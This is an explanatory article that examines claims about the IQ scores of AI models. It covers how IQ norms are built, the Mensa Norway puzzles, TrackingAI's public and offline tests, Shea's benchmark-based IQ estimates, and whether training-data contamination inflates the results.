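# IQ scores for AI models: the popular claims and the objections to them

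## What an IQ score is, and the first attempts to give one to a machine

An IQ score shows how well a person did on a test of mental ability compared with other people who took it. Schools, clinics and researchers have used such scores for about a century. Since 2023, journalists, bloggers and engineers have also given IQ tests to chatbots and published the results. The best-known figures come from the website TrackingAI, the source of the 2024 claim that OpenAI's model o1 had an IQ of 120. Psychologists built the scale from people's results, so knowing what 120 means for a person helps in judging that claim.

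### From right answers to a score

The name "intelligence quotient" comes from an older method. Psychologists once divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. The method makes little sense for adults, since it is unclear what a mental age of 48 would mean for a 40-year-old, and modern tests use a person's rank instead.

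A publisher needs a norm group to get ranks. This is a sample of people whose results determine how each raw score converts to IQ points. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS) is the most widely used IQ test for adults. Its publisher, Pearson (2025), reports a norm group of 2,020 people for the current edition. Pearson collected their results in 2023 and 2024 and matched the sample to the census on five demographic variables.

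Each of these people gets a raw score, which is usually just the points for right answers. The publisher ranks the raw scores and works out what share of the norm group each one beats. It then finds the point on a bell curve (the normal distribution) that has the same share of the curve below it. The distance of that point from the average, counted in standard deviations, is called z, and the IQ score follows from it:

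IQ = 100 + 15z

By convention, IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If a raw score is higher than 90.9% of the norm group's scores, it lies 1.33 standard deviations above the average on a bell curve, which gives an IQ of 100 + 15 × 1.33, or about 120.

| IQ score | z | Percentile | People who score this high or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 1 in 2 |
| 120 | 1.33 | 90.9 | 1 in 11 |
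| 130 | 2.00 | 97.7 | 1 in 44 |
| 136 | 2.40 | 99.2 | 1 in 122 |
| 150 | 3.33 | 99.96 | about 1 in 2,300 |

An IQ score is therefore a rank within a norm group. Because the scale has no true zero point, someone with a score of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as someone with a score of 100. The score also depends on who is in the norm group, since the same answers earn a lower score against a stronger group. Average raw scores rose by the equivalent of roughly three IQ points a decade through much of the 20th century, so publishers have to test new norm groups from time to time.

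The scale is also less reliable at the top. A norm group of 2,020 people should contain about one person at 150 or above, so scores in that range depend more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the people the publisher tested.

### Matrix questions and the Mensa test

The WAIS mixes many kinds of task, and a psychologist gives it in person. The chatbot scores that made headlines mostly come from something much simpler, a set of matrix questions. A matrix question shows a grid of shapes with one missing and asks which option completes the pattern. Here is an easy one, put into words:

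| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| circle, 1 dot | square, 2 dots | triangle, 3 dots |
| square, 1 dot | triangle, 2 dots | circle, 3 dots |
| triangle, 1 dot | circle, 2 dots | ? |

The options are (A) a circle with three dots, (B) a square with two dots, (C) a triangle with three dots, (D) a square with three dots, (E) a square with four dots and (F) a circle with one dot.

Every complete row has one circle, one square and one triangle. The bottom row lacks a square, which leaves B, D and E. The dots go up by one from left to right, so the missing cell needs three dots, and only D fits. Most of the wrong options are meant to catch someone who has found only one of the two rules. Harder questions combine more rules or make them harder to spot, but they still require no vocabulary or school knowledge.

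Mensa is a society for people who score in the top 2% on an IQ test. Its Norwegian branch, Mensa Norway, runs a free online *IQ Test* made up of 35 such puzzles, in order of increasing difficulty, with a 25-minute limit. Each puzzle has six options, so a person who guessed every answer would get about six right. A right answer earns one point, and there is no penalty for a wrong one. The reported scores run from 85 to 145, a range of 60 IQ points over at most 35 right answers, so one extra right answer raises the score by nearly two points on average, and perhaps by more.

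Mensa makes fairly modest claims for the test. Mensa Norway warns on the test's page that it does not replace a professional one. In *IQ testing*, the branch calls it an unauthorized practice version of its supervised test, but still a good indication of a person's level. Mensa International hosts a copy, the *Mensa IQ Challenge*, with the test makers' permission. The organization labels the copy "for entertainment purposes only" and gives no figure to anyone who scores below 100. It adds that people often get different scores on different days, and it lets them retake the test as often as they like.

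### Why psychologists read so much into puzzles

The argument that 25 minutes of circles and squares can indicate whether a person will do well at law school rests on a statistical finding. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on all the others, however different the tests look. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904, and researchers have kept finding it since. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes the largest check, John Carroll's re-analysis of more than 400 studies from the 20th century. The scores correlated positively in every study, and a single component, called the general factor or g, accounted for around 40% of the differences between people, sometimes more.

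Some tests track the general factor much more closely than others. A researcher without time for a full set of tests can use one that tracks it well, and matrix questions are a common choice. Deary and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.8 between test scores at age 11 and national exam results at 16, and moderate correlations between test scores and performance at work. Scores at age 11 also correlate at 0.6 to 0.7 with scores at about 80.

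Nobody knows what causes the correlations behind the general factor, g, and the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed long ago that they could arise without any single underlying ability. If g accounts for 40% of the differences, the other 60% must come from narrower skills, measurement error and luck. We can still infer wider ability from puzzles without knowing the cause, as long as the correlations hold for whoever is taking the test. The evidence that they hold comes from people. Whether AI models show a general factor of their own is a separate question with its own evidence.

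Three terms from the study of testing help in saying what could go wrong when the test-taker is a machine.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the trait it is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, use the example of intelligence to explain that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

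A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same trait in the same way in two groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write this as F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), where X is the test score, ξ is the true level of the trait, g is the group (not the general factor) and F is the distribution of scores. This means that two people with the same level of the trait must have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. A reasoning test in English fails this condition when it is used to compare native speakers with people still learning English, because the learners will score below native speakers who reason no better than they do.

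Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a test's questions, answers or close copies of them. It matters because an intelligence test is supposed to be new to the person taking it. Gignac and Szodorai (2024) say in *Defining intelligence* that test-takers ideally would not even know what type of question to expect. A free online test with unlimited retakes cannot meet that standard even for people.

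### A student project with a nearly average IQ

Programs that solve IQ questions are much older than chatbots. *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, a 2017 review by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, covers about thirty of them, starting with work from the 1960s. Most handled only one kind of question. Many of their builders wanted to learn how people solve such problems, but two researchers at Monash University in Australia had a different aim.

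Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, describe a program of about 960 lines, written in the language Perl. It searched each question for keywords to identify its type. For a number series, it checked a short list of familiar patterns, such as a constant difference, a constant ratio or the Fibonacci rule, and calculated the next term. For a question like "which letters finish a word that begins with *wi* and start a word that ends in *nt*?", it tried entries from a word list until one fitted ("de" works, giving *wide* and *dent*). It could do little else. It had no method for matrices, odd-one-out questions, directions or pictures, and a small change of wording could make it fail.

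The program averaged 96.27 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of 100, but the details make this much less impressive. Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions into a form the program could handle. When they could not present a question at all, as with pictures, they gave the program the average score for random guessing. The program's average also depends heavily on the choice of tests. It averaged about 105 on the eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and scored 108, 84, 60 and 59 on the other four. If a person's scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, as the program's did, a psychologist would suspect a problem with the testing.

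Still, the argument works even if the program is unimpressive. In people, a normal score on Eysenck's tests is decent evidence of a normal ability to reason and learn. The program got that score without having any of that ability, so the score alone cannot establish the ability when the test-taker may be a machine.

In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to test their systems on a specially made set of IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that a program that took an undergraduate a quarter of a semester's work had already passed some ordinary IQ tests. They confirmed that the project was meant to show that such tests are not for machines. They also argued that better software cannot supply the norm group an IQ score needs, because there is no natural population of machines from which to draw one. Anyone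 can write a program that, for example, fails the easy questions and gets the hard ones right.

### ChatGPT's verbal IQ of 155

Unlike the Perl program, ChatGPT could take questions exactly as a psychologist would ask them. Eka Roivainen, a psychologist who assesses patients at Oulu University Hospital in Finland, tried this in early 2023 and described the result in the Scientific American article *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*. He used the third edition of the WAIS, which has six verbal and five nonverbal subtests, and copied the questions into the chat window.

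Roivainen gave ChatGPT five of the eleven subtests: Vocabulary, Similarities, Comprehension, Information and Arithmetic. These involve defining words, saying what two things have in common, explaining what to do in everyday situations, recalling general knowledge and solving sums. He left out all five nonverbal subtests because ChatGPT couldn't see or handle the test materials. He also left out Digit Span, in which a person repeats strings of digits from memory, because he thought ChatGPT had nothing like the short-term memory this subtest measures.

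From the five subtests, Roivainen estimated ChatGPT's verbal IQ at 155, above 99.9% of the 2,450 people in the norm group. On the bell curve, about one person in 8,000 scores that high. A norm group of 2,450 would probably not include anyone at that level, so the exact figure isn't very reliable, but it does show that ChatGPT did about as well on these subtests as the scale can measure. Roivainen had expected at least the Vocabulary subtest to be easy for a system trained on large amounts of online text.

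Roivainen also noted that verbal IQ and full-scale IQ are closely correlated in the norm group, and concluded that ChatGPT "appears to be very intelligent by any human standards". This assumes that a correlation found among people also holds for a chatbot, and later tests show that the assumption can be badly wrong. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, adapted the fourth edition of the WAIS for six models that could read images, all from 2024 or earlier. They included Digit Span, which the models handled without difficulty, though a model that has the digits in its input hardly needs to remember them as a person does. The models' verbal and working-memory scores were mostly at or above the 98th percentile, but on perceptual reasoning, which includes matrix questions, five of the six fell below the 1st percentile.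 The best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 145 on verbal comprehension and 81 on perceptual reasoning. Those models are old now, and Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found that newer ones were much better at abstract visual puzzles. But for the systems closest in time to the one Roivainen tested, a high verbal score did not mean high scores on the rest of the scale.

Roivainen did not really trust the score of 155 either. When he asked ChatGPT for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children, it replied that it could not tell which Sebastian he meant. Because ChatGPT scored very high but also had what he called amusing failures, he concluded that IQ tests alone cannot measure every aspect of intelligence. He thought this was a problem for the definition of intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, which he traced to the psychologist Edwin Boring in 1923.

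That may be the wrong lesson. Deary and colleagues point out that Boring offered the line only as a starting point, for readers who did not yet know the research. The case for IQ tests has always rested on evidence that people's scores correlate with one another and predict how they will do at school and at work, not on defining intelligence as whatever the tests measure. A chatbot's failure on a riddle does not change that evidence, because it comes from people.

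## Public IQ leaderboards and the headlines drawn from them

Roivainen left out the picture puzzles because ChatGPT could not process images. A year later Maxim Lott, who writes the blog Maximum Truth, found a way to give such puzzles to chatbots. Lott runs TrackingAI, a website that quizzes chatbots every day and publishes their answers. He set it up to monitor political bias, and it still gives the models a Political Compass Test alongside the IQ test that made it famous.

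### Thirty-five puzzles in words

In his first attempt, in early 2024, Lott showed several models the images from matrix tests, and all of them failed. But when he read GPT-4's explanations, he noticed that it sometimes reasoned correctly about a picture it had misread. He wanted to know how much of the failure came from bad reasoning rather than bad vision.

In March 2024 he therefore rewrote all 35 Mensa Norway puzzles in words, aiming for descriptions precise enough that a smart blind person could draw the puzzles from them. The grid of circles, squares and dots in the previous section is in roughly this form. Such a description also gives away a small part of the solution, because anyone who writes "a circle with one dot" has already decided that shape and number are the features that matter.

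Lott gave each model the whole test twice and averaged the number of right answers. GPT-4 averaged 13 out of 35, which corresponds to an IQ of 85. Anthropic's Claude 3, which came out while Lott was writing up his results, scored an IQ of 101.

Models that did worse than GPT-4 posed a problem, since Mensa Norway gives no score below 85. Lott had noticed that each right answer was worth three IQ points at that end of the scale, so he simply continued downwards at the same rate. This also gives a score for pure guesswork. With six options per puzzle, a guesser gets 35 × 1/6, or about 5.8, right. That is 7.2 fewer than GPT-4 got, and at three points each the guesser ends up about 21.5 points below 85:

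85 − 3 × (13 − 5.83) ≈ 63.5

A model gets 63.5 points just for replying with a letter. Lott told his readers this and admitted that his extrapolation was not "by-the-book enough" for Mensa Norway. He also published the number of right answers and simulated a million random guessers to see how many each model beat. GPT-4 got 26 answers right over two attempts. A guesser would average 11.7, with a standard deviation of about 3.1, so GPT-4 was clearly doing more than guessing.

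The baseline helps readers interpret the lowest scores on the leaderboard. Voronoi's *Ranked The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026) lists a score of 63 from the previous year for a version of GPT-4o that worked from the images. In a person, 63 would fall in the range of mild intellectual disability, but here it means that the model did no better than it would have by picking letters at random.

### From 120 to 150

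TrackingAI became well known in September 2024, when OpenAI's o1 answered 25 of the 35 puzzles correctly and Lott's leaderboard put its IQ at 120. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* said in its headline that the model was now smarter than nine out of ten people. The article itself was more careful and put AI's IQ between 100 and 120, partly because Lott had also tested o1 on new questions that he kept offline. It also quoted his forecast that AIs should start scoring above 140 in 2026.

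The models reached that level slightly early on the public test. In April 2025, CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported the next record. By December, *IQ of AI* (Dogra, 2025) listed GPT-5.2 Pro at 147 and two other models at 141. In April 2026, CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported a new record of 150.

Some later reports give GPT-5.4 Pro a score of 145 instead. VentureBeat (2026), for example, has it tied with Grok-4.20 Expert Mode, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Voronoi's 2026 ranking has the same tie but labels OpenAI's model "GPT 5.4 Pro (Vision)". Most likely, the model scored 150 on the puzzles in words and 145 on the puzzles in images, and some reports left out the "Vision" label.

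The next big headline, in July 2026, reported GPT-5.6's score of 136 on the offline test. 凤凰网's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title calls 130 the "genius line", mentions only in passing that models had passed 140 on the public test long before.

| Reported | Model | Public-test score | Right answers out of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | GPT-4 | 85 | 13 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | 101 | about 18 or 19 |
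| September 2024 | o1 | 120 | 25 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | about 30 or 31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 | about 34 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 150 | about 35 |

The counts of right answers for GPT-4 and o1 are published figures. The other counts are estimates from a straight line through those two results, with each right answer worth about 2.9 IQ points.

The last two scores in the table are above 145, the highest score on Mensa Norway's scale. Averaging several attempts cannot explain them, since an average is never higher than the best score in it. TrackingAI must have converted right answers to IQ points in some other way. Neither Dogra nor CryptoSlate mentions this. A perfect test would score 149 on the straight line and 151 at Lott's rate of three points per question. So if TrackingAI extends the scale at the top as Lott did at the bottom, a model that gets all or nearly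 all the questions right will score about 150.

If that guess is correct, GPT-5.4 Pro had nearly reached the test's maximum score. A person who gave the same answers would score 145.

### What 35 questions can settle

Even in the middle of the scale, 35 questions give a rough result. Suppose that o1 could solve five out of seven of all the puzzles that might have been on the test, which is the rate it managed on the ones it got. On another set of 35 it would again average 25 right answers, but it might be lucky or unlucky with the selection. The standard deviation is

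√(35 × 25/35 × 10/35) ≈ 2.7 right answers

or about 8 IQ points at three points each. About two-thirds of such sets would put o1 between 112 and 128, which means above anywhere from 79% to 97% of people. The usual 95% range is twice as wide and runs from 104 to 136.

This formula treats all puzzles as equally hard. Mensa Norway's puzzles range from easy to difficult, and a good solver will get the easy ones right in any set, so the real error is probably somewhat smaller. Comparisons between models are also more reliable than the scores themselves. Since o1 and o3 were given the same 35 puzzles, an unusually easy set would have raised both scores.

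TrackingAI averages each model's seven most recent attempts, according to CryptoSlate. A chatbot may answer the same question differently on different days, and averaging seven attempts makes that variation about 2.6 times smaller (the square root of seven), but it doesn't make up for having so few questions. A model that gave the same 35 answers every time would get seven identical scores, which would look perfectly precise but still depend on which puzzles Olav Hoel Dørum, whom Mensa International credits with the questions and the scoring, chose to write. CryptoSlate adds that TrackingAI published no standard deviation or confidence interval with o3's score.

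Repeated results for the same model give some idea of how stable the scores are. OpenAI's o3 scored 136 in April 2025 and 135 in Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025), published in June. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick went from 106 in April to 107 in December, but GPT-4o went from 95 to 109 over the same months, a large change for an average of seven attempts. OpenAI may have updated the model without changing its name, or Lott may have changed part of the procedure. Journalists would have found a different IQ for GPT-4o depending on when they looked it up.

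The formula stops being useful near the top of the scale. It gives an error of zero for a perfect score, which cannot be right because a model that solves only 92% of such puzzles will still get all 35 right about one time in twenty. A perfect score therefore doesn't distinguish that model from one that never makes a mistake.

In its article on GPT-5.4 Pro, CryptoSlate argued that a jump from 136 to 150 "suggests acceleration rather than drift". The jump amounts to about five puzzles and took a year, whereas the 16-point rise from o1 to o3 took seven months. By these figures, progress slowed, but that conclusion would be just as weak, because a model that already solves 30 of 35 puzzles can solve only five more.

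Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has estimated that AI improves by "one standard deviation of IQ" a year, or 15 points, though he called the estimate unscientific. The best public-test score rose faster than that, from 101 to 150 in about two years. It cannot keep rising at that rate because the test has no questions left on which to gain points.

### "Smarter than" most people

Most of the headlines turn the score into a share of humanity, and journalists often get the conversion wrong, in both directions.

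| IQ score | What the report claims | What the bell curve gives |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | above roughly 98% of people (Dogra) | above about 96% |
| 130 | only about 1% of people reach it (凤凰网) | about 2.3% reach it |
| 136 | above approximately 98% (CryptoSlate) | above about 99.2% |
| 141 | in the top 1–2% (Dogra) | in the top 0.3% |
| 150 | above 99.96% (CryptoSlate) | above 99.96% |

The 98% in the report on o3 probably comes from Mensa's top-2% entry requirement. The conversion for 150 is right, but Mensa Norway does not award that score. Voronoi's 2025 chart labels 130 and above "genius level", which is generous for a range that one person in 44 reaches.

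CryptoSlate makes a more serious mistake in describing how TrackingAI tests the models. It writes that each model gets a statement, chooses between "Strongly Disagree", "Disagree", "Agree" and "Strongly Agree", and defends its choice in two to five sentences. This procedure wouldn't work for matrix puzzles, but it fits the Political Compass Test, the other test on Lott's site. CryptoSlate almost certainly took its account from there, so the other details in that passage, such as repeating a question up to ten times when a model refuses to answer, may not apply to the IQ test.

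Even if the percentages were correct, "smarter than nine out of ten people" could only mean that o1 solved more of these 35 puzzles than nine out of ten people would. The people also had to look at the pictures and finish in 25 minutes.

CryptoSlate's article on GPT-5.4 Pro associates a score of 150 with people like Albert Einstein and Richard Feynman, and suggests that the score feeds into companies' decisions about automation and headcount. It also raises the question of whether growth in machine intelligence is starting to behave like a macroeconomic variable that investors should weigh alongside inflation and interest rates. The article concedes that IQ-style tests are a noisy proxy for general capability, but points out that GPT-5.4 also did well on tests of coding, computer use and office work. That is a reasonable argument for taking the model seriously, but it depends entirely on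 those other results. An employer can learn more about a model's ability to do office work from a test of that work than from a puzzle score.

Lott's own claims in March 2024 were more modest. He wrote that the ranking helped him choose which AIs to try, and that it helped him think about AI capability and existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. A rough ranking may be good enough for choosing a chatbot. But the scores are only informative about existential risk if they track the abilities that could make an AI system dangerous, and results on shape puzzles alone cannot establish that.

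### An IQ without an IQ test

In May 2026, another set of IQ scores spread across social media, this time from AI IQ, a site by Ryan Shea, an engineer and investor who co-founded the blockchain platform Stacks. The site scored about 50 models without giving any of them an IQ test. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an IQ of about 136, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 132.

Shea starts from 12 existing AI benchmarks, which VentureBeat lists in full, and sorts them into four areas:

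| Area | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, FrontierMath Tier 4, AIME, ProofBench |
| Programming | Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Verified, SciCode |
| Academic knowledge and reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, GPQA Diamond |

Only the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of colored grids, look much like an IQ test. For every benchmark Shea has drawn a curve that turns a model's result into IQ points. The site then takes a plain average of the four areas:

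IQ = ¼ (IQ_Abstract + IQ_Math + IQ_Prog + IQ_Acad)

Shea limits how much the easier benchmarks, and those that models may have seen in training, can contribute to the score. A model also needs results in at least two areas. The site fills gaps in a way that lowers the score, so companies don't gain by leaving out their worst results, but a model's IQ can rise just because someone ran it on a missing benchmark.

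The averaging is simple, so the IQ scores depend mainly on the curves. A test publisher gets the equivalent curve from a norm group, but Shea has no such group for his 12 benchmarks, and for several of them one would not help much. On FrontierMath, for example, which consists of advanced mathematics problems, nearly everyone in a random sample of adults would score zero. Someone therefore has to decide what IQ a given result corresponds to, and the site calls its curves "hand-calibrated".

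Small decisions of this kind can change the order at the top. If a different curve gave Opus 4.7 another 20 points in mathematics and left GPT-5.5's score unchanged, Opus 4.7 would gain five points overall and take first place.

VentureBeat quotes an X user who complained of a "complete lack of transparency" about how Shea made and checked the curves. This is a little unfair, since the site names its benchmarks and shows the shape of each curve. But it does not publish the raw data or the curves' exact formulas, so outsiders cannot recalculate GPT-5.5's score of 136.

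AI IQ also publishes an "EQ" score for emotional intelligence, where the hand adjustment is easier to see. Half of the score comes from a benchmark that Anthropic's Claude judges. Shea worried that Claude would favor Anthropic's models, so he subtracts 200 points from their ratings on that benchmark. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, so the correction is large. Shea deserves credit for disclosing it, but VentureBeat reports no measurement of the bias that would justify 200 points rather than 100 or 300.

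Another writer on X asked why nobody gave the models an official, Mensa-grade test. VentureBeat replied that TrackingAI already does, but TrackingAI uses Mensa Norway's online test, which Mensa Norway warns is no substitute for the professional tests that Mensa gives.

By the summer of 2026, o3 had scored 136 on Mensa Norway's puzzles, GPT-5.5 had averaged 136 across Shea's curves, and GPT-5.6 had scored 136 on Lott's offline test. A reader could easily mistake these for three measurements of the same thing.

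Shea does not claim that his scores are equivalent to human IQs. *AI Benchmarking Site Maps LLMs on a Human IQ Scale* quotes his documentation, which describes the scores as "an intuitive frame of reference, not a claim of equivalence". The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a similar index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These look like IQ scores, but Epoch AI chose the two values for convenience and warns that a single value means nothing on its own. Its index is for comparing models with one another. Shea's scores could do that equally well without being called IQ. Calling them IQ adds a comparison with people, and the only support for that comparison is a set of curves that Shea drew by hand.

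## Training-data contamination: published and unpublished questions compared

Of the three scores of 136, only GPT-5.6's came from questions that are not on the internet. Anyone can open Mensa Norway's test and copy its 35 puzzles, and AI companies train their models on huge collections of web pages. A model's score on the public test may therefore partly reflect puzzles that were in its training data.

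### Memorized answers and practice

The strong form of the objection is that the model has seen these exact questions and their answers, so it can pick the right option from memory without solving anything. The weak form is that the model has seen thousands of similar puzzles and learned how they usually work, which is closer to practice than to memorization.

Kowatek's *Why IQ is a poor test for AI*, a repost of a TechCrunch article from February 2025, quotes Mike Cook, a research fellow at King's College London. Cook said that IQ tests tend to repeat very similar patterns, that taking them is "a pretty foolproof way to raise your IQ", and that every model has in effect done this. The article adds that the web is full of example IQ test questions.

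Matrix puzzles suit this kind of preparation because puzzle writers often reuse rules like the two in the first section's example. An experienced solver can try a list of likely rules instead of working each one out from scratch. Sanghi and Dowe's Perl program did much the same with number series.

Practice also makes the comparison with people unfair, since most members of a norm group have presumably done few such puzzles. Someone who practiced them for a year before the test could outscore people who reason just as well.

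New questions can test whether a model has memorized published answers, because those answers don't help with new questions. But practice on similar questions can raise scores on new ones too, and this test can't rule that out.

### What is known about the offline test

Lott introduced the offline test in September 2024 to find out whether memorization explained o1's score of 120. The Deep Dive credits him with creating the questions, while TrackingAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* names no author. TrackingAI does not publish the offline test's question text, answers or images, but it does post the models' answers to the Mensa Norway puzzles for visitors to compare. Many of those answers are right and could end up in later models' training data.

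CryptoSlate puts the number of offline questions at 100. That figure may be wrong, because the same article seems to mistake the political quiz for the IQ test, and TrackingAI's own page gives no number.

TrackingAI's page also describes no norm group for the offline test and no formula for converting right answers to IQ points. An offline score of 116 should mean that a model did better than about 86% of people, but nobody can check this without a norm group. Lott may have asked people to take both tests, or he may have applied the public test's scale to the new questions. If he reused the scale, any difference in difficulty between the tests would look like a difference in IQ.

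### The gap between the two scores

In its report on o3, CryptoSlate gives these scores from April 2025:

| Model | Public test | Offline test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| o1 Pro | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| o1 Pro, working from images | 86 | 97 | −11 |

Either memorization or a harder offline test would produce the gaps in the first four rows. CryptoSlate called the offline test "harder" a year later but gave no evidence. The four gaps are not independent pieces of evidence, because the models all answered the same questions, and an unusually easy public set would create a gap for every model.

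Chance alone could also account for much of the gap. With only 35 questions, a public score has an error of up to about 8 points. If the offline test is about as precise, the error in the difference between the two scores is

√(8² + 8²) ≈ 11 points

Gaps of 9, 15 and 20 are then all less than two standard deviations from zero.

The gap averages about 19 points, but its variation from model to model is more informative. If the offline test were harder by a fixed amount, every model would lose roughly the same number of points, but Llama 4 Maverick lost 9 and GPT-4o lost 31. A model that had memorized many of the public answers should lose the most, so GPT-4o is the most suspicious case. It solved a fair number of the public puzzles, but its offline score of 64 is close to 63.5, Lott's baseline for random guessing on the public test. If the offline test uses the same scale, GPT-4o did about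 as well on it as random guessing would.

Even this is weak evidence. The difference of 22 points between GPT-4o's gap and Maverick's has an error of about 16, and the largest and smallest of four gaps will often differ by that much by chance. A weak model could also show a large gap without having memorized anything. Mensa Norway's test starts with easy puzzles, and such a model might solve those and little else. If the offline test has few easy puzzles, the model's score there would drop to the level of guessing.

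The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with memorization. When o1 Pro worked from images, it scored 11 points higher on the offline test than on the public one. The Mensa puzzles appear online as pictures, so memorizing them from the web should have helped o1 Pro at least as much with images as with text. Perhaps the offline pictures are easier for a model to read, or the descriptions of the public puzzles give away more of the solution than those of the offline puzzles. o1 Pro may also have seen some of the descriptions, since Lott published some of them in 2024. The gap for the text version may have as much to do with the wording of the descriptions as with memorization.

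Jaš and Gams (2025), in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, report that between May 2024 and September 2025 TrackingAI's top public score rose from about 80 to about 140, and its top offline score from about 70 to 125. They take the steeper rise on the public test as a sign of contamination. But the two rises, 60 and 55 points, are nearly the same, and the starting value of 80 is hard to reconcile with Claude 3's score of 101 in March 2024. If the public scores started from 101, they rose by about 39 points, less than the offline scores.

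Their better argument is that older models hold up fairly well against newer ones on the public test, while nearly all the best offline scores belong to recent models. Memorization could explain this, because it would help an old model only on the public questions. But so could the public test's maximum score, which limits only the newest models.

The order of the models is better evidence about memorization than the gap between their scores on the two tests. In September 2024 every model scored lower offline, according to What's brewing in AI's *o1 has an IQ of ≈120*, but o1 kept a large lead over the next best. Neither this newsletter nor The Deep Dive gives o1's offline score, though The Deep Dive's range of 100 to 120 for AI's IQ suggests that it was around 100. If o1 had beaten the older models by remembering answers, its lead should have shrunk on questions that none of them had seen.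 The four models that worked from text in April 2025 also ranked in the same order on both tests.

Results for individual questions would allow a better test for memorization. Mensa Norway's puzzles get steadily harder, so a model that solves them should fail mostly near the end, whereas difficulty should matter little to a model that has memorized the answers. TrackingAI publishes a chart of how many image-reading models got each question right, so outsiders can at least check where failures cluster for the models as a group.

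### A score of 136 on unpublished questions

ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the offline scores from July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 136, as did versions that worked from images. Claude Fable 5 followed with 130, and GPT-5.6 Luna Max and Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 117 to 123. No model had passed 130 on this test before, and according to 凤凰网, the leading models had been stuck just below that mark for the previous year.

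The identical scores are a little strange if the test really has 100 questions. Each question would then be worth about one IQ point, so several versions would be unlikely to average exactly 136 over seven attempts unless they kept missing the same puzzles. A shorter test would make such ties more likely.

These results count heavily against the strong form of the objection. Memorizing Mensa Norway's answers doesn't help a model solve different puzzles, so GPT-5.6 must have solved most of the offline questions in some other way. The best offline score reached 136 only 15 months after o3 scored 136 on the public test. If the two scales are comparable, memorization made the models look at most 15 months more advanced than they were.

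Using unpublished questions does not answer the weak form of the contamination objection, because a model that has practiced on thousands of matrix puzzles will do well on unpublished ones too. TrackingAI seems to accept this. According to CryptoSlate, TrackingAI's researchers acknowledge that their precautions do not rule out indirect exposure or a model having learned the format.

The offline test may also be getting less secure with use. To test models that run on a company's servers, TrackingAI has to send the questions there, and it has done so since September 2024, with several attempts per model. Whether a company keeps the questions and trains on them depends on its terms and on how the tester connects to the model. TrackingAI doesn't need to send the answers, but a company could have a stronger model work them out. No source reports that this has happened. The September 2024 results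 are the least exposed to this risk because the questions were new then, and they had been in use for nearly two years by the time GPT-5.6 took the test.

### Altered and newly written puzzles

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by generating the puzzles with a program. They can then produce as many as they need and control exactly how the new puzzles differ from the old ones.

*Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025) did this with I-RAVEN, a published set of computer-generated matrix puzzles. The models got the puzzles as numbers instead of pictures. In the altered version, called I-RAVEN-X, each row has ten cells instead of three, and the numbers cover a much wider range. The researchers also added irrelevant numbers. In one example, each cell contains 13 numbers. The first three follow a rule. Along the top row, for instance, the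 second number runs 854, 853, 852 and so on, and the third is always 889. The other ten are random, and the prompt has no instruction to ignore them.

Another change makes the values uncertain, so the model has to find the rule without being sure of any number. In one example, *I-RAVEN-X* (2025) gives a value as 916 with probability 0.21, 917 with probability 0.53 and 918 with probability 0.26.

OpenAI's o3-mini got 86.6% of the original puzzles right but 17.0% of the hardest altered ones, where guessing would give 12.5%. DeepSeek R1 fell from 80.6% to 23.2%. Both models date from early 2025, and current ones may do much better.

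The large drop shows that these two models' skill at ordinary matrix puzzles did not carry over to unusual ones, as one would expect if the practice objection is right. But it does not show that the models had memorized the originals, because the altered puzzles are also harder. A puzzle with 29 filled cells of 13 numbers each contains 377 numbers, and most people would struggle with it however well they reason. As with the offline test, the lower scores could come from the puzzles' novelty, their difficulty, or both.

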